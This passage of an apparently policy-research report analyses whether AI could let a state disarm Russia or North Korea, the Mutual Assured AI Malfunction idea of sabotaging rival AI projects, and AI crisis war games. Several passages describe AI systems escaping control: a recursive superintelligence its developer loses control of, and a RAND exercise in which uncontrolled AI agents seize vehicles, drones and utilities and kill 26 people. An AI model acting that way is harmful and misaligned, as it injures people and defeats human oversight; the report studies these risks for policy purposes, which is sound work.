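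Much of this disagreement is about pace. Stefanick assumes that American, Russian and Chinese sensors improve in parallel, while Pimpale assumes that one country pulls far ahead. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, submarines designed to evade today's sensors would face sensors improved by the equivalent of a century of progress at today's pace. Stefanick's 20-year estimate does not cover this scenario, which is a thought experiment rather than a forecast. Even this faster research would not remove physical obstacles to detection such as opaque seawater and ice cover.

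In the mid-1980s the US Navy could locate most Soviet missile submarines, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The navy had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 but only about 50 by 2022, so to do the same again it would need drones to make up the difference.

### Mobile launchers and silos

Russia keeps most of its mobile launchers in garrisons during peacetime, so an attacker who struck with complete surprise would know where those launchers were. If Russia had warning, the launchers would drive out and hide. AI is well suited to searching for them because American satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine, and the launchers' size and shape are well known.

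The attacker then has to hit a moving vehicle. At an assumed 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its starting point by the time a missile arrived 30 minutes later, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If the missile took 10 minutes, the area would be about 140 square kilometres. Roads and forests narrow the search, but the attacker would still need to track each launcher almost continuously or bombard a large area.

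Russia could make tracking harder with simple methods, such as nets over roads, decoy vehicles, tunnels and driving under cloud, though radar satellites can see through cloud. It has also deployed a laser called Peresvet with at least five mobile missile divisions, possibly to blind spy satellites. In a crisis, Russia could also shoot at the satellites.

Unlike mobile launchers, silos are in known locations, but only a near-direct hit destroys them. AI would help less against silos, except by improving missile guidance. Pimpale cites work by Lieber and Press suggesting that very accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads and reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to attack. But bombarding large areas to hit mobile launchers would probably take big warheads, so the low death toll is plausible only if the launchers are still at their bases.

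### Intercepting what is left

The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target, according to Pimpale. Russia can add decoys, which are much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy said a system under discussion might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Pimpale's case for AI depends on this difference in cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would win, and the United States could afford perhaps 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

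The evidence for such a large fall in price is weak. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, a rocket would still cost a third to half as much as before. To cut the price to a tenth, AI would also have to eliminate two-thirds to four-fifths of the cost of building and launching the rockets. Some of that cost is also office work, and parts would become cheaper, but companies would still have to pay for factories, fuel and technicians.

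### How many warheads would survive

Suppose Russia has 900 warheads in silos, 200 on mobile launchers and 600 on submarines. An attack that destroys 99 percent of the warheads in silos and 95 percent of the rest would still leave 49 on average.

The kill rates and the split of warheads between silos and mobile launchers are invented. Kristensen and colleagues, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), estimate how many warheads each type of missile carries, and their figures put far more on mobile launchers than in silos. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) casts doubt on whether Russia's oldest heavy missiles are still in their silos, and assumes more warheads on each mobile missile. The table applies the same kill rates to the invented split and to the figures from both sources.

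| Location | Share destroyed | Simple example: warheads → survivors | Kristensen and colleagues | Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 99% | 900 → 9 | 334 → 3 | 192 → 2 |
| Mobile launchers | 95% | 200 → 10 | 558 → 28 | 738 → 37 |
| Submarines | 95% | 600 → 30 | 704 → 35 | 544 → 27 |
| Total | | 1,700 → 49 | 1,596 → 66 | 1,474 → 66 |

The two estimates differ on the silos, but both give 66 surviving warheads because silo warheads hardly affect the result. The calculation leaves out about 200 warheads at bomber bases, which are easy targets, and all of Russia's shorter-range weapons. Some of the 66 warheads would fail or never receive a launch order.

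An average is misleading for submarines because each one either survives with all its missiles or is lost with all of them. Suppose five are at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all five is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 percent. That leaves a 23 percent chance that at least one escapes, and each Russian submarine carries roughly 64 warheads.

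The submarines' fates would probably not be independent. If a single decoy or software fault could hide all five, the attacker would have a 95 percent chance of destroying all five and a 5 percent chance of missing them all. The average number of surviving warheads would still be 16, but the chance that all five submarines escape, with about 320 warheads, would rise from one in 3 million to one in 20. A president would have to decide whether to attack without knowing which case was closer to the truth, because nobody can test a disarming attack in advance.

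Mobile launchers are even harder to eliminate completely because there are so many. If each of the 198 independently had a 5 percent chance of surviving, the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 26,000.

If today's 44 interceptors each got one shot at the 66 survivors, they would stop about 24 and leave 42. Whether 42 warheads would deter an attack is a political question. Many academics think they would, since each would be several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. American policymakers have long put more value on limiting the damage, reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A president who already believed war was unavoidable might attack on those terms, but it is hard to imagine one doing so in peacetime to secure a lead in AI.

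### Two to five years

Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build all this once it had a sufficient AI lead. The estimate is a judgment rather than a calculation, and Pimpale names mass production of sensors as a major uncertainty. Satellites would take at least a year or two even with very capable AI, and new submarines would take five to seven years.

The assessment is set in the mid-2030s and forecasts that AI will handle multi-day tasks by the early 2030s. AI has advanced faster, and the best models of late 2026 often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The lead could therefore come earlier, but much of the pace afterwards would still depend on how quickly factories can produce hardware and rockets can be launched.

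In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. Adding Pimpale's estimate of two to five years to build the means of defeating Russia's deterrent gives a date between the end of 2029 and the end of 2032. In the slowdown ending, an American-led world government appears in 2030, so Russia would keep a working deterrent through most or all of that story unless superintelligence could build much faster than Pimpale expects.

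Winter-Levy and Lalwani are generally sceptical, but they accept that very fast progress in AI could change their view, depending on whether threatened states can adapt as quickly. They add that governments absorb new technology slowly, and that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly of the 1940s to disarm the Soviet Union. The most worrying case is that AI suddenly lets the United States learn much more from data it already collects, because Russia could see new satellites and interceptors but might never notice better analysis.

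Russia is likely to keep its ability to retaliate for at least the first few years after an AI breakthrough, because one surviving submarine or a few surviving launchers would be enough to strike back.

### How Russia could respond

Russia could quickly improve its chances by raising its alert level. If it sent all 11 available submarines to sea instead of five, and the kill rate stayed the same, the chance that at least one escaped would rise from 23 to 43 percent. It could not keep this up for long, because crews need rest and submarines need repairs.

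Russia could also load stored warheads onto existing missiles, which would increase its deployed force by up to 60 percent, to almost 2,900 warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that this would take days for bombers, months for submarines and years for land-based missiles. An attacker would have no more targets to find, but each missile that survived would do more damage. According to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to modernise their arsenals, including by deploying more long-range weapons.

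A third option is to make retaliation less dependent on leaders surviving an attack. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. Winter-Levy described it as designed to retaliate automatically if an attack appeared to have destroyed the leadership. Pimpale writes instead that Perimeter passes the authority to launch to officers in a bunker, who then decide, and that Soviet planners rejected full automation because of the risk of accidental war. Russia also has three missiles thought to carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, to broadcast launch orders if other channels fail. Greater fear of an American strike could lead Moscow to remove the officers from the process.

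Russia is also developing weapons that avoid missile defences. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean and explode near a port, and a single submarine could reportedly carry six. It would be slow, but retaliation does not have to be fast. Russia tested it in October 2025, though Kristensen and colleagues did not think it was operational by March 2026. Another of these weapons, the Burevestnik cruise missile, has failed nearly a dozen tests. American officials also say Russia is working on a nuclear weapon for use in space, which could threaten the satellites that an AI-aided attack would depend on.

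The most extreme possibility Goldstein and Salib raise is that a government could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by exploding a large stockpile at home. No missile defence could stop that, but the government would find it hard to convince anyone that it meant to starve its own people.

Pimpale argues that a country with better AI could defeat each countermeasure faster than Russia could invent new ones. That may be true of a contest between sensors and stealth technology, but much of Russia's response would be cheap and simple, and it only needs to create enough doubt to deter an attacker. Russia could also try to sabotage the American AI project before the lead became decisive, which would also be dangerous.

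### The danger of fear alone

Russia could react to fear of an AI-aided disarming strike even if such a strike were impossible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the nuclear risks countries take with AI depend on their beliefs about technological progress as well as on the progress itself. Moscow would have to act on its beliefs years before it could check them. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar network in 2028 and is already developing the Golden Dome missile defence. Both have other uses, but a worried Russian general would see them as the first steps towards a disarming strike.

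The measures that protect an arsenal also make accidents more likely. Mobile launchers that drive faster crash more often. Officers able to launch without orders from Moscow could do so by mistake. A shorter decision time makes a false alarm harder to recognise. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported sunlight reflected off clouds as American missiles. In 1980 the US national security adviser was a minute away from telephoning the president about a Soviet attack when he learned it was a false alarm.

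A deterrent that survives by always being ready to fire is a poor result for both sides, because even a small increase in the yearly risk of an accidental launch adds up. In a hypothetical case where a higher alert level raised that risk from 0.1 to 1 percent a year, the risk over ten years would rise from 1 to almost 10 percent.

A deliberate Russian first strike is less likely, because the United States would certainly retaliate, while the danger Russia hoped to avoid might not exist. The Modern War Institute adds that uncertainty can also calm a crisis, since an attacker that cannot trust its sensors has good reason to wait. American officials could lower the risk, with almost no downside, by not boasting about AI as a wonder weapon.

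### North Korea's smaller margin

North Korea would lose its deterrent much sooner than Russia would. If an attacker destroyed 95 percent of its 60 or so warheads, about three would survive, and the United States could fire 14 of its existing interceptors at each. North Korea is also less than a hundredth the size of Russia, so its mobile launchers are easier to find, and it has no known missile submarine as hard to track as Russia's.

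An attack on North Korea would still be very risky, because it could fire its surviving weapons at Seoul or Tokyo, which the interceptors in the United States do not protect. Winter-Levy noted that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's but still cannot make it do much against its will.

But South Korea already plans to strike the North's weapons with conventional missiles if it has to, and AI-aided tracking could make that plan more credible without any decision by the United States. North Korea would then fear attack from two countries, which would give it more reason to carry out the automatic launch that its 2022 law describes.

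## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the states outside the race

A state that fears a rival's AI project could try to disable it with hackers, saboteurs or missiles before making a nuclear threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such sabotage already restrains the leading AI powers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their paper is mainly about the United States and China, but a saboteur does not need frontier AI of its own, so Russia and North Korea could in principle take part.

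### What counts as a bid for dominance

Under MAIM, rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, and the expectation of sabotage discourages states from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues use "dominance" mainly to mean a "strategic monopoly", in which one state's AI overturns the nuclear balance and leaves every rival at its mercy. They distinguish this from a lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure but not its nuclear deterrent.

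The most obvious route to a monopoly is what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design the next generation of AI without human help. In the paper's example, an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed is copied 10,000 times. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a year would bring a decade's worth. Rivals would have reason to fear such a project because the leader could use its AI to dominate them, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.

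It is hard to say where ordinary AI development ends and such a bid begins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of this feedback may already be visible, because AI companies rely so much on AI to write their code. Yet no public evidence shows that any government has sabotaged an American laboratory to slow it down. Either no project has yet become such a bid, or such bids do not provoke sabotage as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

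### From spying to war

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder. The table adds what Russia and North Korea have already done or could do at each step.

| Step | Examples from Hendrycks and colleagues | Russia | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading AI developers' messages, getting into their devices | Decades of experience | Hackers and remote workers inside technology companies |
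| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often | No publicly known case against an AI company | No publicly known case against an AI company |
| Open cyberattack | Attacking a data centre or its power plant, deleting code | Attacks on power grids in Ukraine and Poland | The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants | Missiles, and hired saboteurs in Europe | Missiles |
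| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening things unrelated to AI | Nuclear threats | Nuclear threats |

Iran reached the fourth step in 2026, when it struck Amazon's data centres, but it did so in a war that had nothing to do with the AI race.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because quieter methods would be enough. The results of a training run are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, so engineers might mistake a hacker's work for a software fault. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. However, sabotage that nobody notices does not deter anyone, because a company that blames a failed training run on bad luck will start another. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to attack has to be common knowledge, so a saboteur would eventually have to give up secrecy.

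Proponents of MAIM believe it is already the default because AI projects are much easier to attack than to defend. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. On this view, governments do not need a treaty, but they do have to recognise their situation. The resulting standoff would not last for ever, but it would give them time and a reason to agree on inspections.

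### Which rivals count

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if "any" rival thinks the state's AI project poses an unacceptable risk. The chance of sabotage therefore rises with the number of rivals. Suppose that each rival has a 20 percent chance of attacking, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attack is then 20 percent with one rival and 49 percent with three. Whether the project was attacked would depend heavily on the most nervous or worst-informed government, and an understanding with Beijing would not protect it from Moscow.

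Two of the three authors did include Russia when they presented the idea to a wider audience in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. They wrote that if America came close to superintelligence, Xi Jinping might threaten sabotage, and so might Vladimir Putin, who has "little chance" of getting the technology first.

The strategy would treat North Korea differently from Russia. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced chips away from rogue actors, among whom they count terrorist groups and "small pariah states". North Korea would be one of those states. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a later defence of MAIM, compares keeping chips from rogue actors to the American interest in Russia knowing where its own nuclear material is. Russia thus appears as a power that others can deter and even work with.

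Keeping chips from North Korea would stop it from running powerful AI, but would do little to stop it from sabotaging someone else's. Its hackers robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025 without needing a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues want only rational actors to hold dangerous AI, but MAIM also depends on saboteurs being careful, which chip controls cannot ensure.

### Three premises, written for China

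Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three premises. Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote them with China as the saboteur:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI to prevent this.
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

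Delaney puts the chances at about 70, 60 and 60 percent. Each assumes that the earlier premises hold, so multiplying the figures gives a chance of about 25 percent that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI development by at least six months.

Delaney notes that the same logic could apply to Russia, which may even have more reason to attack because it cannot compete in AI. Delaney is right about the motive, but Russia's weakness in AI also changes the other premises, mostly in ways that make MAIM less likely to work.

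### Does Russia expect to lose everything?

Delaney counts a country as losing nearly all its power if its government falls or it stops being a great power. Whether this happens depends on the size of the American lead, so China could avoid it by staying close behind, but Russia cannot. However, Russia has a much larger nuclear arsenal than China, and Delaney's main reason for doubting the first premise is that even a superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power. Russia is likely to keep its ability to retaliate for at least a few years after an AI breakthrough.

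MAIM depends less on whether this is true than on what leaders believe. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that the case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that governments are rational and understand what is at stake. They argue that the same assumption counts against racing, because rivals who understand the stakes will see an American project as a threat to their existence and may attack it before it is finished. They expect this of China and Russia in particular.

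On this view, the United States can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals have not grasped the importance of superintelligence, do not know how far the American project has got, or think they can still win. Russia cannot realistically think it will win. A country with plenty of chips might use stolen research to keep pace and so have less need to attack, but Russia lacks the chips.

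That leaves the possibility that Russia has not grasped the stakes. Katzke and Futerman reject this explanation because the United States would have no reason to race if its rivals were unaware of the stakes. Their argument holds for China but not for Russia, since the United States could race against a China that understood the stakes while Russia paid little attention.

In 2017 Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. But Russian leaders' reactions to events in 2026 do not suggest that they expect superintelligence to end Russia's independence.

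In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, agreed that AI development should slow down, The Moscow Times reported. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just called for limits on AI that improves itself, because people could not keep up with it. A government that feared American superintelligence should have welcomed a slowdown. Kirill Dmitriev, who heads Russia's sovereign wealth fund and is Putin's special representative for foreign investment, instead wrote that "you can't put the genie back in the bottle", according to the state broadcaster RT. Vesti, another state outlet, says he was responding to a *Financial Times* report on the proposal.

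The Russian business press was suspicious of the Americans' motives. Experts told Vedomosti that the market was expecting a bubble to burst and that investors were hearing about safety threats instead. The radio station BFM said that the men calling for a slowdown had started the race themselves, and reported that Beijing saw the proposed slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

The Russian foreign ministry came closer to describing a threat in October. Washington had begun to call AI "super intelligence", arguing that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound unreal. In Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov said the change fitted an American strategy of technological dominance and moved away from the principle of human control over important decisions. He also complained about sanctions, a growing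 digital divide and the concentration of technology in a few countries and corporations.

Alimov was objecting to a new name for ordinary AI, so his statement is weak evidence of whether Moscow expects superintelligence in this report's sense, AI far better than people at nearly everything. His complaints reflect a fear of exclusion and dependence, much like Putin's worry that someone could switch off foreign AI. Alimov did not mention Russia losing its nuclear deterrent. Dmitriev's remark fits MAIM even less, because there is little reason to sabotage something that nobody can slow down.

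This evidence is limited because Dmitriev deals with investors rather than weapons, and Russian generals may be writing much more alarmed assessments in secret. But Russia cannot deter Washington with fears it keeps secret. When it wanted NATO to leave Kaliningrad alone, it sent a diplomatic note that mentioned nuclear weapons. As far as outsiders know, it has sent no such message about AI.

Russian opinion could change quickly, and American statements might contribute. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope, from 2024, that AI could give democracies lasting military superiority and lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, and Putin has called its collapse the greatest geopolitical catastrophe of the century.

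### When sabotage would pay

Suppose that Russia's leaders did become convinced of the danger. If they did nothing, there would be a chance q that America came to dominate Russia, at a cost to them of D. Sabotage would prevent this with probability s, so its expected benefit is s × q × D. But it would also add a chance r of nuclear war, at a cost of N. Sabotage pays if

s × q × D > r × N

If s and q are both 0.5, and domination is 60 percent as bad as nuclear war, the left side is 0.15 × N. Russia should then attack only if it thinks the added risk of nuclear war is below 15 percent. The table varies these invented figures.

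| Assumption | s | q | D as a share of N | r must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 15% |
| Sabotage usually buys only a short delay | 0.1 | 0.5 | 60% | 3% |
| Russia trusts its nuclear deterrent | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60% | 3% |
| Short delay and a trusted deterrent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| Domination is as bad as nuclear war | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 25% |

The most important number is probably s, the chance that sabotage prevents domination rather than merely causing damage. A delay helps Russia only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as a treaty or a second superintelligence that keeps the first in check. If that second superintelligence were Chinese, Russia might have exchanged one dominant power for another, and it shares a border of more than 4,000 kilometres with China.

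The risk r depends on the method. If r is above 30 percent, no method passes the test in the starting case, even one that is certain to work. A missile attack on the United States would probably exceed that limit, since American officers might assume the missiles were nuclear. Hacking is far safer. After Russia's attack on Polish energy companies, Britain and the EU imposed sanctions, and nobody went to war. If a similar attack on an American data centre carried a one in 1,000 risk of nuclear war, it would pass the test even with a one in 300 chance of preventing domination.

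Hired saboteurs fall in between. Delaney suggests that China could secretly pay American criminals to cut cables or even blow up data centres. Russia has already tried this in Europe. In 2025 a British court jailed several men over a fire at a London warehouse linked to Ukraine. Their leader had organised it for Russia's Wagner Group. Investigators would at first treat a similar fire at an American data centre as a crime rather than an act of war, and proving who ordered it could take months.

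If Russia acted on this reasoning, it would probably carry out many small attacks and avoid large ones. That would be a nuisance for AI companies but not much of a deterrent. Delaney counts the second premise as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. In the earlier example of a company with five equal sites, wrecking the transformers at one site delayed the company by 54 days if it had no spares. To cause a six-month delay, saboteurs would have to do this at four of the five sites, and do the same to each of the company's American rivals.

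Russia might also leave an attack on the American project to China. If China was going to sabotage the project anyway, a Russian attack would add little to the chance of success, but Russia would still risk retaliation. Both governments could reason this way, in which case neither would attack.

### Doubts about preventive war

Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union before it became too strong, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these are precedents only for proposing or considering a preventive attack.

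Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that governments would attack over AI. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres might work better, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine one going to war with the other over "ostensibly harmless activity". All these doubts apply to a Russian attack on the United States. The doubt about cyberattacks matters even more in Russia's case, because a cyberattack is the only kind of attack it could carry out at an acceptable risk.

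Rendall and colleagues offer the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a counterexample. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war then, and they think a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself. This is a serious argument, but Washington had advantages in 1962 that Moscow would lack: photographs of the missiles, a simple demand for their removal, and far stronger forces in the area. The Soviet side may be the better comparison. Moscow was behind in long-range missiles and sent shorter-range ones to Cuba partly to make up for it, so a weaker nuclear power does sometimes take a huge risk to avoid falling further behind.

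The risk of nuclear war would probably also grow as the race went on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that fear of disarming attacks would push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert. A cyberattack that led only to sanctions in 2026 might be taken for the start of a war a few years later. Sabotage would therefore be safest for Russia early in the race, when Russia would be least sure that it was necessary.

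### Would Washington back down?

Delaney expects the United States to give way to China, mainly because American voters would rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world, and because China could offer to limit its own AI in return, so that both countries slowed down together.

Russia cannot offer to limit its own AI in return, because it has no frontier AI to limit. If the United States slowed down to satisfy Russia alone, it would give up part of its lead over China, which a president would find very hard to defend. Washington might find it easier to pay for guards, spare transformers and better network security. It has also heard so many Russian nuclear threats since 2022 that a new one about AI would need something more, such as visible preparations, to be believed.

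Russia's chances on Delaney's scale are therefore lower. Guesses of 50, 40 and 30 percent for the three premises give a product of 6 percent, about a quarter of Delaney's figure for China. These are only guesses, but the third premise would have to be far more likely than it looks for Russia to stop American AI alone. Russia would have more influence if it joined a Chinese threat, because China could then make the concessions.

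### Nuclear weapons as a last resort

Some researchers think a nuclear arsenal might be enough to deter dangerous AI development without any sabotage. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) divides countries into superpowers, which can compete for superintelligence, and middle powers, which cannot. Its summary does not classify Russia, but by this standard Russia is a middle power with a very large arsenal. Such countries could use their nuclear weapons as a deterrent if they were worried enough, but their red lines would be "hazy and terminal", which would make the deterrence very unreliable.

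A red line is hazy if nobody can say exactly which training run or model would cross it, and terminal if the response cannot begin small. Delaney argues that hazy red lines can still deter, using the example that NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member country shoots it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if there were never any response. That works partly because shooting down one aircraft is a limited act, whereas a nuclear strike on a data centre could not serve as a mild first warning.

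Russia could take smaller steps first, which a country with only nuclear weapons could not. It could begin with a cyberattack to show that it was serious, as Delaney imagines China doing. But the steps Russia can take safely do little damage, and doing enough damage could start a nuclear war.

The alternative for a middle power is the Vassal's Wager, described in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, in which the country backs one superpower and hopes that it wins. Russia would be backing China, which would have to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a war with the United States. Even then, nothing would force China to respect Russia's independence. The Kremlin already distrusts Beijing, so it is unlikely to make this bet willingly.

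The research group Forethought advises middle powers to keep their second-strike nuclear capability for bargaining rather than for use. They would bargain for a superintelligence that refuses to crush other countries. Forethought also mentions placing American data centres where others could easily attack them, perhaps in space, to make it harder for the United States to break its promises. Russia would like that arrangement, but it is hard to see why Washington would agree.

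The United States could also reduce other countries' motive to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that adversaries might risk nuclear war to protect their sovereignty, and considers writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behaviour. In the calculation above, q would fall if Russia believed a promise to respect its sovereignty. Delaney doubts that any such promise could bind a country strong enough to ignore everyone else. Moscow would probably doubt it too, since it does not trust American assurances about missile defence.

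### North Korea as a saboteur

North Korea's leaders are probably easier to convince than Russia's that American AI is dangerous. They have long treated the United States as a threat to their survival, and their small nuclear arsenal would lose its value before Russia's did. The first premise is therefore fairly plausible if someone in Pyongyang is following AI closely.

For Kim Jong Un, losing a conventional war would be about as bad as a nuclear war, so r has to include any war that would end his rule. That makes physical attacks even less attractive for North Korea than for Russia. Hacking is still fairly safe, but North Korea's hackers are supposed to earn money, a concern Russia's can largely ignore. If they wreck a training run, they reveal that they are inside the network and lose the chance to steal from it.

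Limiting security at AI laboratories would help MAIM, but it would also help North Korea. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might not want laboratories to reach RAND's highest security level, because rivals need to see what a laboratory is doing and be able to hack it. But a laboratory cannot leave its network open only to responsible saboteurs, so North Korean thieves may be able to enter a network that Chinese intelligence can enter.

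Washington is very unlikely to stop developing AI at North Korea's demand, but Delaney mentions one weapon that might force it to stop. A few nuclear explosions high above the United States could produce electromagnetic pulses that damage power grids and electronics across the country and set AI back by years. North Korea may be able to do this with its existing missiles, but American retaliation would destroy the regime, so the threat would be believable only if Kim already thought he was about to lose everything.

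Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections of each other's AI projects. North Korea would have little use for an inspection, so if its hackers gained control of an important training run, they would be more likely to ask for a ransom or an end to sanctions.

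## War games, agreements and when to give these states a role

Hundreds of officials and researchers have practised for AI crises in war games, though no government is known to have received an ultimatum over its AI projects. Players take the roles of states or companies and decide, turn by turn, how to act in a scenario. Most AI war games focus on the United States and China, as the written scenarios do.

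### Who sits at the table

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race between the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. Sides that were losing often turned to military conflict. This doesn't confirm the worry about Russia, because Russia would be losing from the start, while the losers in the game were serious competitors who could still hope to win. The paper first appeared in 2024, so the players knew much weaker AI than today's.

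RAND has since run a series of two-hour exercises, usually with ten to 16 players, who advise the US President on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players do not know who is responsible until a week later in the story, when they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control did it.

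The players wanted very different responses depending on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they would treat the attack as an act of war and try to forestall Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. A Russian or North Korean attack could therefore do far more harm than its direct damage if Washington blamed China. The players also asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

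*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a second RAND exercise, in which American spies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already reached it and asks the government for support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing.

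Of the RAND exercises, the one about biological weapons gives spoiler states the most room. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 people responded to a pandemic that starts when an AI-generated virus escapes by accident, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular attackers. Under the first approach, it hardly matters whether the next attacker is North Korea or a terrorist group.

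European officials have played a similar exercise, described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, in which criminals use a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appears, and the government loses most of its influence over how people use the technology. North Korean hackers could easily replace the criminals in the exercise, though ministers would then have to consider how to punish a nuclear-armed state.

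The AI Futures Project runs games based on *AI 2027*. In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, Adler describes one with a dozen players, including one acting as the US President and another representing everyone working on AI safety. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined its values. Each 30-minute round covered a few months.

Two of the group's other games were more relevant to spoilers. In one, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's compute. Taiwan then mattered much more, because each month of its chip production was a larger share of the remaining compute. In the other, the United States proposed a treaty to pause AI. China could not get even Brazil to support a counterproposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States. Russia would probably be less afraid, since it is already under heavy American sanctions.

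| Exercise | Runs | Players' roles | Source of the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 43 | The United States, China and AI developers | The AI race |
| Smith and colleagues | 4 | Senior US officials | Unknown attacker, then rogue AI |
| Predd and colleagues | 6 | Advisers to the US President | Chinese AGI programme |
| Shenk and colleagues | 10 | People recommending a US response | AI-generated virus; several states and groups |
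| RAND (Europe) | 3 | Cabinet ministers | Criminals |
| AI Futures Project | At least 3 | Governments, AI companies, the safety community and the AI itself | Rapid AI progress |

China is also the main foreign actor in two other exercises. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, players responded to news of Chinese AGI. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent played China and attacked the contractors that move supplies for the US military, then the software that forecasts what the military will need.

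The roles named in these accounts do not include Russia, North Korea or Iran. Other games may include them, and a facilitator can announce that one of them has acted.

### War games with Russia as the adversary

Russia does appear in war games about other subjects. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, tested how American policymakers would respond to deadly cyberattacks from various adversaries. The players found it hardest to identify the attacker in the Russia game, according to the text reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). They responded more slowly and tentatively the less sure they were that a government was responsible, and one player summed up the advice as "hurry up and wait".

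That is a useful warning for an AI company, because the hours after an attack may be when the government most needs to decide whether to shut down a data centre. But the designers chose how much evidence the players would see, so the result may reflect how they wrote the scenario more than anything particular to Russia.

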